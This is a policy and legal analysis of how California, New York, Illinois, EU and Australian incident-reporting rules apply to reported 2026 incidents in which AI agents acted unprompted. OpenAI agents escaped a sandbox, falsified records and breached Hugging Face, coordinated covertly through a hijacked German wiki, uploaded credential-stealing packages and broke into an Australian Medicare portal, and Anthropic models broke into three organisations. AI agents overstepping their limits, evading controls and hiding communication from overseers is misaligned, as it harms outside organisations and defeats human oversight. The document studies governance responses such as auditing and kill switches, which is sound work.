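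In September a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, and the limit is sensible, because an office that watches for AI catastrophes does not need to know whenever a criminal tricks an OpenAI employee into revealing a password. But it does not answer the critics, who were complaining that a developer's own models had attacked a third party without being instructed to. Newsom's office gave a better defence, saying that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

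Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but by September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may be right, because SB 1047 treated autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, and critical failures of a developer's controls, as possible safety incidents even if nobody was injured. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about remoteness. SB 1047's mandatory audits would probably have made more difference than its definition of a safety incident. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the state could by now have been setting up those audits.

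Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. It is therefore just as unclear whether the Hugging Face incident would have qualified under either law.

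New York is stricter in other respects. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and already supervises their cybersecurity. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The shorter deadline achieves little while the definition stays this narrow. If the breach had been reportable from 20 July, when OpenAI linked it to its agents, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly before either date. A developer that takes three weeks to decide whether an event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" could also argue that New York's 72 hours began only when it decided.

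Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028, a requirement that California dropped. An annual audit is too slow to catch a three-day break-in, but the warning signs at OpenAI had been building for about three months, so a competent auditor might have had time to ask about them. Arnold and Llerena are less happy with the limits that some state laws place on sharing what officials learn about internal use. They say such information is much less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois", because the federal government will usually take the lead when national security is involved.

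All three laws cover only frontier models. In a memo responding to New York's new rules, Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting on the much larger population of AI agents outside the frontier companies. By early 2026, they write, half of the agents people had downloaded were built to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Their argument resembles Newsom's 2024 objection to SB 1047, and it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed.

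### Proposals for a wider duty

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked that the law require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. Engadget describes this as a reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill in 2024", but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, also calls SB 53 a law that OpenAI had opposed.

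Fortune (2026) asked whether tighter rules would also protect OpenAI from competitors. The concern has some merit. OpenAI says it has already introduced better monitoring, so the requirement would add little to its costs, while a smaller frontier developer might have to build such a system from scratch. That is a reason to check the proposal's details, but it does not make monitoring a bad idea. The larger problem is that OpenAI's wording closely fits its own breach but fits other incidents less well.

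On 18 September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* directed the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The agency had to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. It also had to consider placing independent evaluators inside the companies, verifying the safety documents that companies file, and requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models.

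In LawAI's proposal, Arnold and Llerena object that the current law requires a report only after a developer has established deception or increased risk, although officials need the report to find those things out. They would keep loss of control and deception as sufficient grounds for reporting, but not require them. Developers would also report unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. Many of these are easier to observe. For example, a company can often tell from its logs that a model has entered someone else's server, but it might argue for months about whether the model was deceptive.

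Arnold and Llerena also propose giving officials power to refine the rules and to investigate. The four items SB 53 requires in a report would not have shown how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI could have complied with a one-paragraph report that did not mention the alert of 27 June.

GovAI recommends that incident reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face identify its attackers sooner.

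Another gap in SB 53 is that it requires frontier developers to report incidents involving only their frontier models. The statute encourages them to report incidents involving their other general-purpose models but does not require it. A company might train a smaller model for hacking with fewer than 10^26 operations, lose control of it, and have no duty to report the incident to the state. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents with any of their models, without extending the duty to every small company that trains a model.

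The table applies the main options to incidents from 2026. OpenAI asked for monitoring, so the table has to assume that California would turn the company's wording into a trigger for reporting. The last column uses a simple, observable test of the kind LawAI's argument supports. The answers are judgements, and only the one on Hugging Face under current law is backed by an official ruling.

| Incident | SB 53 as it stands | OpenAI's August wording | Any unauthorised use of an outside system |
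|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents use exposed Hugging Face login tokens in May | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face in July | No, according to Cal OES, though deception is arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Probably not | Only if they exposed confidential information | Yes |
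| Anthropic's model submits 20 visa applications | No | Probably not | Arguable, since the form was open to the public |

### Too many reports, or too few tests

A broad trigger would also produce many reports. OpenAI's agents, for example, exchanged tens of thousands of messages without permission. If each episode of forbidden behaviour had required its own form, Cal OES would have received many near-identical reports, and OpenAI's responders would have been filling in forms instead of securing the network. An agency with few AI specialists might then miss an important report.

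Arnold and Llerena sensibly answer most of this by proposing a light reporting duty for a broad category of events and requiring long or fast reports only for the worst. Developers could report the rest periodically, and SB 53's quarterly summaries on internal use are already a suitable channel for that. If an urgent report would interfere with containing an incident, Arnold and Llerena would accept a phased duty like the one Wei and Heim suggest.

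It is harder to keep reporting laws from discouraging the tests that uncover problems. SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment of risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that if assessments trigger reports and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company gains by assessing less often or less thoroughly. The same danger applies to reviews of old tests. The Assembly's background paper notes that Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing past evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. If the law had imposed large fines for late reporting, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against the review.

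This seems a more serious problem than too many reports, because officials can sort through extra reports but can't get results from a test that nobody ran. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for testing and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly.

Voluntary disclosure has a similar flaw, though, because a company that describes its failures attracts scrutiny that a quieter rival avoids. When KQED wrote about this in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, and outsiders could not tell whether the others had been more careful or just less open. Meta had disclosed incidents of its own by September. If every developer has to report, being candid is less of a disadvantage.

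### Auditors, a kill switch and a 48-hour deadline

Newsom had signed two laws on auditing in September, shortly before his executive order. SB 813 requires the state to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 January 2028, and the executive order told officials to publish the criteria for applicants by 1 May 2027. The legislators behind the bill had once proposed a safe harbour for developers as well. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The two laws give California a supply of approved auditors, but Newsom left his advisers the question of whether large developers must let them in.

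The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, its deadline, and Newsom released it two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also proposes wider incident reporting and a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

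CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. Newsom's advisers and LawAI disagree on this point, since Arnold and Llerena thought that events like the Hugging Face breach might allow a more relaxed schedule. A 48-hour deadline is workable if the first report can be a few lines long. If the report has to explain what happened, OpenAI could not have met the deadline in July, because the company was still correcting basic facts a week after its first announcement.

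The recommendations on auditors address several weaknesses in the METR inquiry. Licensed auditors would have enough access to do their work and would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies, so that developers no longer choose them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies because they hoped the companies would keep working with them.

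The kill switch attracted the most attention. It would let officials order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and Cal OES would investigate after every order. The power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI only linked its agents to the attack a week after it ended. It would be useful only if monitoring and reporting worked much faster than they did in July.

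Xavier Becerra, who won the November election to succeed Newsom, promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates also supported the recommendations. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the work on independent evaluation. Cuéllar helped write the Carnegie report on SB 53 before he joined Anthropic. The same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks its agents had carried out.

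The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned on 7 December. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after such incidents. At that point, California still gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and still used the definition that had failed to cover the Hugging Face incident.

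## The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents

Cal OES concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach to California, but OpenAI did report it to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July 2026 that OpenAI had sent a notification. OpenAI had publicly announced its role on 21 July.

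On this evidence the EU seems to have the better law, but lawyers disagree about whether that law required the report. OpenAI also filed no report after its agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby code, with hundreds of packages in May.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

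### A definition written for AI systems

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add other models. The duty applies regardless of the provider's revenue.

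The Act distinguishes between a model, essentially a set of weights, and a system, a working product built around a model, such as a customer-service chatbot. The original proposal covered only systems. Lawmakers added rules for models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but kept a definition of "serious incident" that they had written for systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an October 2026 article by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, traces most of the duty's problems to this mismatch.

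Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

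DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

Suppose a model breaks into an accountancy firm's computers and copies every client's file. Nobody is hurt, and an accountancy firm is not critical infrastructure. Even if the model had shut down a power company for three days, the disruption would arguably have been reversible, since engineers restored service. The best argument for a duty to report the theft is probably that it violated the clients' right to data protection, but that depends on what was in the files and whether the theft infringed a legal obligation.

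Copying someone's files may not count as "harm to property", because the owner still has them. LawAI says that "property", at least where the Act deals with systems, appears to mean physical objects. Article 73 places a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission (2025) has issued draft guidance on it that expressly does not cover Article 55. The draft's test for property harm, as Taylor Wessing (2025) describes it, includes the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage. These factors fit physical damage, such as a warehouse fire, much better than the copying of a database.

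The same difficulty arises with the Hugging Face breach. It killed nobody, and LawAI says that Hugging Face does not yet count as critical infrastructure in EU law and that nothing on the public record suggests a serious enough infringement of fundamental rights. The argument for such an infringement would be stronger if the large private file that the agents took from a user's account held personal data about many people. Otherwise the only remaining ground is harm to property, and the agents damaged nothing physical. OpenAI therefore probably had nothing to report under the bare text of the definition.

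### "Serious cybersecurity breach"

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) addressed this gap a year before the breach. Paragraph 103 extends the duty to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Its examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, meaning that someone, or the model itself, copies them out of a secure environment.

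The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses similar language. Independent experts helped to write the Code, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it. Under Measure 9.3 of its safety and security chapter, a signatory must report "if the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" one of the following:

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline for the first report |
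|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must also report if it has good reason to suspect that its model caused the incident. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This is close to the phased duty that Wei and Heim suggest, and unlike SB 53 it requires follow-up. A cybersecurity breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading.

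Neither the guidelines nor the Code is binding. The guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the Act, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. But only the Commission enforces these duties, and it has said that it will base enforcement on the guidelines. For companies that commit to the Code, it will focus on whether they comply, and it may count compliance in their favour when setting a fine. Other companies have to justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information. OpenAI, which signed the Code, could still argue in court that paragraph 103 goes beyond the Act, but it would first have to explain why it had not followed the Code.

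It is less clear whether a "serious cybersecurity breach" includes one in which the model is the attacker. A breach "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" most naturally means that somebody has broken into the developer's data centre. LawAI responds that "self-exfiltration" shows a model can cause the breach. That is only partly convincing, because a model that exfiltrates its own weights breaches its developer's security, not a third party's.

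LawAI's wider reading seems better, and the Code supports it more than the narrower one. Measure 9.3 depends on whether the model's involvement led to a breach, regardless of whose security failed, and the Code lists offensive hacking by models among the systemic risks that signatories must address. Paragraph 103 also explains that breaches are included because they may bear on a provider's other duties under Article 55. One of those duties is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a model's attack on an outside company is relevant to it.

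The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this to European data-breach rules, under which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. The statement is useful, but it doesn't stop the AI Office from concluding from a report that the company violated a different part of Article 55 by having inadequate security. A European code also can't determine how an American court uses the facts in a report if a victim's lawyers obtain a copy.

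### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

If the breach falls under Measure 9.3, OpenAI appears to have reported in time. It realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so the five-day deadline would have been 25 July, and the Commission had the notification by 23 July. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI said it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. The deadline depends on what the company knew, not what it should have known, so the warnings in May do not change it.

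The breach must also be "serious", which neither the guidelines nor the Code defines for this purpose. LawAI cites the number of agents, their escape from controls meant to isolate them, and the falsified records as evidence of seriousness. These facts mostly show how worrying the models' behaviour was. The administrator-level access to several clusters of Hugging Face's machines is at least as strong an argument, because it would make a breach serious no matter who carried it out.

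OpenAI's strongest objection would be that the Act did not apply. The Act generally covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. Most of the attacking agents ran OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Only about 35 ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days after the test runs began and two days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Read literally, the Act leaves the internal model out, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank CEP, adds that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market and that Article 55(1)(c) relates to market access. Fairness also supports this reading, since a company that the Commission can fine for not reporting should be able to tell from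 the text what it has to report. Lawmakers exempted research on purpose, and a court may be reluctant to undo that because an experiment went badly.

The opposing, purposive reading starts from the purpose of incident reporting, which is to tell regulators about dangers that only developers can see. This is a respectable legal argument because the EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's aims and context as well as its wording.

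The Commission's guidelines give this view some further support. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and providers must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that life. Some lawyers therefore think that the provider of a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of development, even though the duties can't be enforced until launch. This supports applying the duties to Sol, but not to a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The guidelines also treat any later version that a provider develops from the same training run as the same model. If OpenAI had built the internal model from the same run as one of its products, the internal model would be much harder to treat as separate and unreleased.

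A model can also count as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot might qualify, but a research prototype being tested for hacking ability seems unlikely to.

Article 2(8) itself has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* mentions this exception but reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable to these incidents. It also reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's position makes practical sense, since a test that reaches a live company's servers is no longer a private experiment. But OpenAI did not set out to test its models on Hugging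 Face, and a rule about where companies choose to test does not easily cover an accident.

The duty to report is easier to establish for Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI has reporting duties for Sol because it is a released product available in Europe. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement was the more natural trigger for a report, though it sees a technical question about whether Sol was on the market "before" the incident, which was already under way when Sol was released. The Act and the Code cover indirect causes, so Sol need not have been the main attacker. Once Sol's involvement brought the breach within the Act, the report also had to cover the internal model, because a report that left out the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information".

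OpenAI could reply that the breach would have happened without the 35 Sol agents among the 700. This is a fair point about causation, and whether it holds depends on what those 35 agents did. On balance the argument for a duty to report seems stronger, but it relies heavily on the fact that OpenAI happened to be testing a commercial model alongside its prototype. If every agent had run the internal model, the literal reading would have been much harder to reject.

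Test conditions matter less under the AI Act than under SB 53, which has an exclusion for certain evaluations. LawAI points out that the AI Act itself requires adversarial testing, and sees no reason why switching off safeguards for a test should excuse a company from reporting an incident that results.

### The incident OpenAI did not report

Some of the packages that OpenAI's agents uploaded to RubyGems in May tried to steal users' credentials. In September, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, presents this as a failure to comply with EU rules, but acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Commission has not announced a finding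 that OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI did file a report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. Their count is better evidence than the figure of 18,000 messages in the OECD's AI-written summary. Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report arrived. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* rightly calls the timing "the whole question", since the takeover began in the spring.

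These choices follow no obvious principle. Packages designed to steal passwords look more like a cybersecurity breach than messages on a little-used wiki do. OpenAI may have had good reasons, such as judging that the packages caused little harm, and LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty played a part. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

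The Commission confirmed the Hugging Face and wiki reports only after the incidents had become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the duty gave the AI Office early notice. A reporting law is most valuable for incidents that would otherwise stay secret, and there is little public evidence so far of how well the EU's duty works for such incidents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties it was supervising. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a company to reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with California's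 maximum of $1 million per violation.

The late start doesn't necessarily rule out fines for earlier incidents. Under the guidelines, fines will apply from August 2026 to providers that were "not fully compliant on that date". If OpenAI owed a report in the spring and still had not filed it in August, that might count as a continuing violation, though OpenAI would surely dispute both that it owed the report and that the violation was continuing.

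So far the Commission has mainly requested information. On 1 September it confirmed that it had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which she said covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), these requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three break-ins, and the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Hardwareluxx reported, also in October, that the Commission had not established a violation or imposed a penalty.

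These requests are a sensible first step. They also show an advantage of the EU's rules over California's, under which Cal OES cannot demand a follow-up report. But the AI Office could send them only because it already knew about the incidents.

### Proposals to close the gaps

LawAI's simplest proposal is for the Commission to amend its guidelines, which requires no new legislation. The Commission has already promised to review them when experience or technology makes that necessary. The amended guidelines would confirm that a "serious cybersecurity breach" includes attacks by a model. They would also cover near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk, and incidents involving other dangers in the Code, such as chemical weapons and loss of control.

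Confirming that attacks count would be a clear improvement. The near-miss test is less attractive because it resembles the "materially increased catastrophic risk" standard that caused so much trouble in California. For SB 53, LawAI itself recommends a list of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out an autonomous cyberattack. With a similar list in the EU, OpenAI would have known whether to report RubyGems without anyone having to estimate systemic risk.

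Internal models are harder to cover through guidelines. LawAI would require reports on models that a company uses only internally if they have a substantial, or perhaps a foreseeable, impact within the EU, but it admits that the Act may not support this reading. If the courts agreed with Küsters, guidelines could not overrule them and the EU would have to amend the Act. That would take longer, but the case for it is strong, because the victim of a break-in suffers the same damage whether or not the attacker's model is for sale.

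The remaining proposal is to reward companies that report. A full safe harbour, as in aviation, would protect them from sanctions. LawAI also describes a softer version, in which the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and would focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. However, it is difficult to check that a company has reported everything. A company that expects nobody to discover its unreported incidents has little reason to report them in exchange for leniency, so rewards would work best alongside inspections or independent auditors.

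The AI Office's information could also help other governments. Article 78(5) allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with regulators in countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena urged the United States in July to use this provision, arguing that setting up such a system would cost little compared with the benefit to public safety. American officials might then learn from the EU about an incident in San Francisco that the developer had no duty to report to California. However, the AI Office can share only the information it holds, which did not include a formal report on RubyGems.

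## The Australian Medicare portal breach and existing cyber reporting rules

Most cyber reporting rules are written for cases where the organisation under attack finds out first. But when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, the government learned of the attack only because OpenAI told it.

In an internal test, OpenAI had the agent look for figures on Australian medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service instead. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, runs this portal for researchers who need aggregate figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages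 of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models.

The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the portal's public interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, which seems right given what is known. The attack was more clearly unprompted than the one on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had asked this agent for statistics and had not given it a hacking task.

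### How Services Australia found out

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) counts 54 days from the break-in to the discovery and another 30 before OpenAI told the government. He argues that even if nobody intended the agent's actions, OpenAI was responsible for reporting them once it knew about them.

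OpenAI emailed its notice at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, to an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, followed by the public on 24 September.

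The government therefore accounts for 14 of the 98 days between the break-in and the public announcement. Its staff had rated the incident's impact "low". Information Age also reports that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so the agency was not pressing for openness either.

The most dangerous part of the delay was probably the 35 days from 11 August to 15 September, when OpenAI had evidence of a flaw in a government server that anyone could exploit without a password. The server stayed online, and Services Australia could not fix the flaw because it did not know about it. There is no sign that anyone else used the flaw.

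Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough." He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, another reason was that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Marles in early September without mentioning the breach. Kwon said Altman did not know about it at the time, though others at the company did.

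By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

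### Who had to tell the victim?

Apparently no one was required to notify the authorities. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged at the hearing that doing so was at their discretion.

Australia's cyber reporting laws place the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the attack. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents affecting their own assets. The Privacy Act requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify the regulator and the people concerned if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. Neither provision required OpenAI to report its agent's attack on somebody else's server. As far as the evidence shows, Services Australia had no patients to notify either, and its briefing for the minister stated that the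 breach had no regulatory implications.

The law sometimes puts this duty on the person who caused the damage. In many American states, a driver who hits an empty parked car has to find the owner or leave a note. The owner may not notice the dent for days and might never learn who made it. A developer whose agent breaks into a server is in a similar position, except that the server's owner may never notice the break-in.

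AI-specific laws do not fill this gap. Neither California's SB 53 nor Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model has broken into. The distinction between telling the government and telling the victim hardly mattered in Australia, because the government was the victim. But a small company cannot summon an OpenAI executive to a hearing, and without notice from the developer, it may have no way of learning that it needs to repair its server.

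A developer that gives notice early will sometimes be wrong, and a false alarm can waste several days of the recipient's time. Kwon nevertheless told the inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI has since moved faster, alerting the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC. A first notice needs only the affected server, the time of the attack and whatever the developer knows about the flaw. The developer should also have to confirm that someone has read the notice, because otherwise it could meet the deadline with an email the victim never reads.

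### The clocks in ordinary cyber law

In the United States, the main general law on reporting cyberattacks is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It instructs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write the detailed rules, and the law's reporting duties do not apply until a final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 that would cover more than 300,000 organisations, but it missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

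In the EU, the NIS2 Directive covers organisations that provide important services, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software.

| Law | Who reports | Main deadlines | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies | 72 hours for a substantial incident; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Once a final rule takes effect |
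| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australia) | Operators of critical infrastructure | 12 hours if the incident significantly affects the service; 72 hours for lesser incidents | Since 2022 |
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as health and energy | Warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month later | Through national laws, due by October 2024 |
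| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a fix | Since 11 September 2026 |

The deadlines in the last row apply to a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. For a severe incident affecting a product's security, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. The maker must also inform affected users, who may need to install a fix or switch something off.

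Suppose an American developer's agent breaks into a hospital in Antwerp through a flaw in its records software and copies its files. Under NIS2, the hospital has to send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, so the deadline doesn't start running if the hospital never notices. The software company has to report the flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack, but the best evidence may be in the developer's logs in San Francisco. The developer has no duty under either law merely because its agent carried out the attack.

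A developer might have duties under these laws in another role. As a cloud provider, it may have to report disruptions to its own service under NIS2, and as a software seller, it may have to report flaws in its software. If OpenAI's agents knocked out an OpenAI service that NIS2 covers, the disruption could be reportable even though the attack came from inside. But a developer whose agents attack an outside hospital has suffered no disruption to its own service.

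The Cyber Resilience Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in JFrog's server software before the Act's reporting duty began. If this happened now, a company in JFrog's position would have a day to decide whether an AI agent with no human attacker behind it counts as a malicious actor. It would be sensible to assume that it does, since other customers running the same software face the same danger, but the legislators were probably thinking of criminals and spies.

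Some evidence suggests that mandatory notice reduces harm, though it comes from a different kind of breach. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that American laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches reduced identity theft from those breaches by 6.1% on average. The Kesari study that Wei and Heim cite found a somewhat larger effect from reporting to state attorneys general. A consumer who knows that a thief has her details can freeze her credit. These estimates support the case for telling victims, but neither measures attacks by AI agents. The European duties are too new for a comparable estimate.

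### Reporting channels borrowed from other fields

Many jurisdictions rely on older laws, as Australia does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use frontier models. They include the EU, Australia, Brazil, India and Korea, but not the United States or China.

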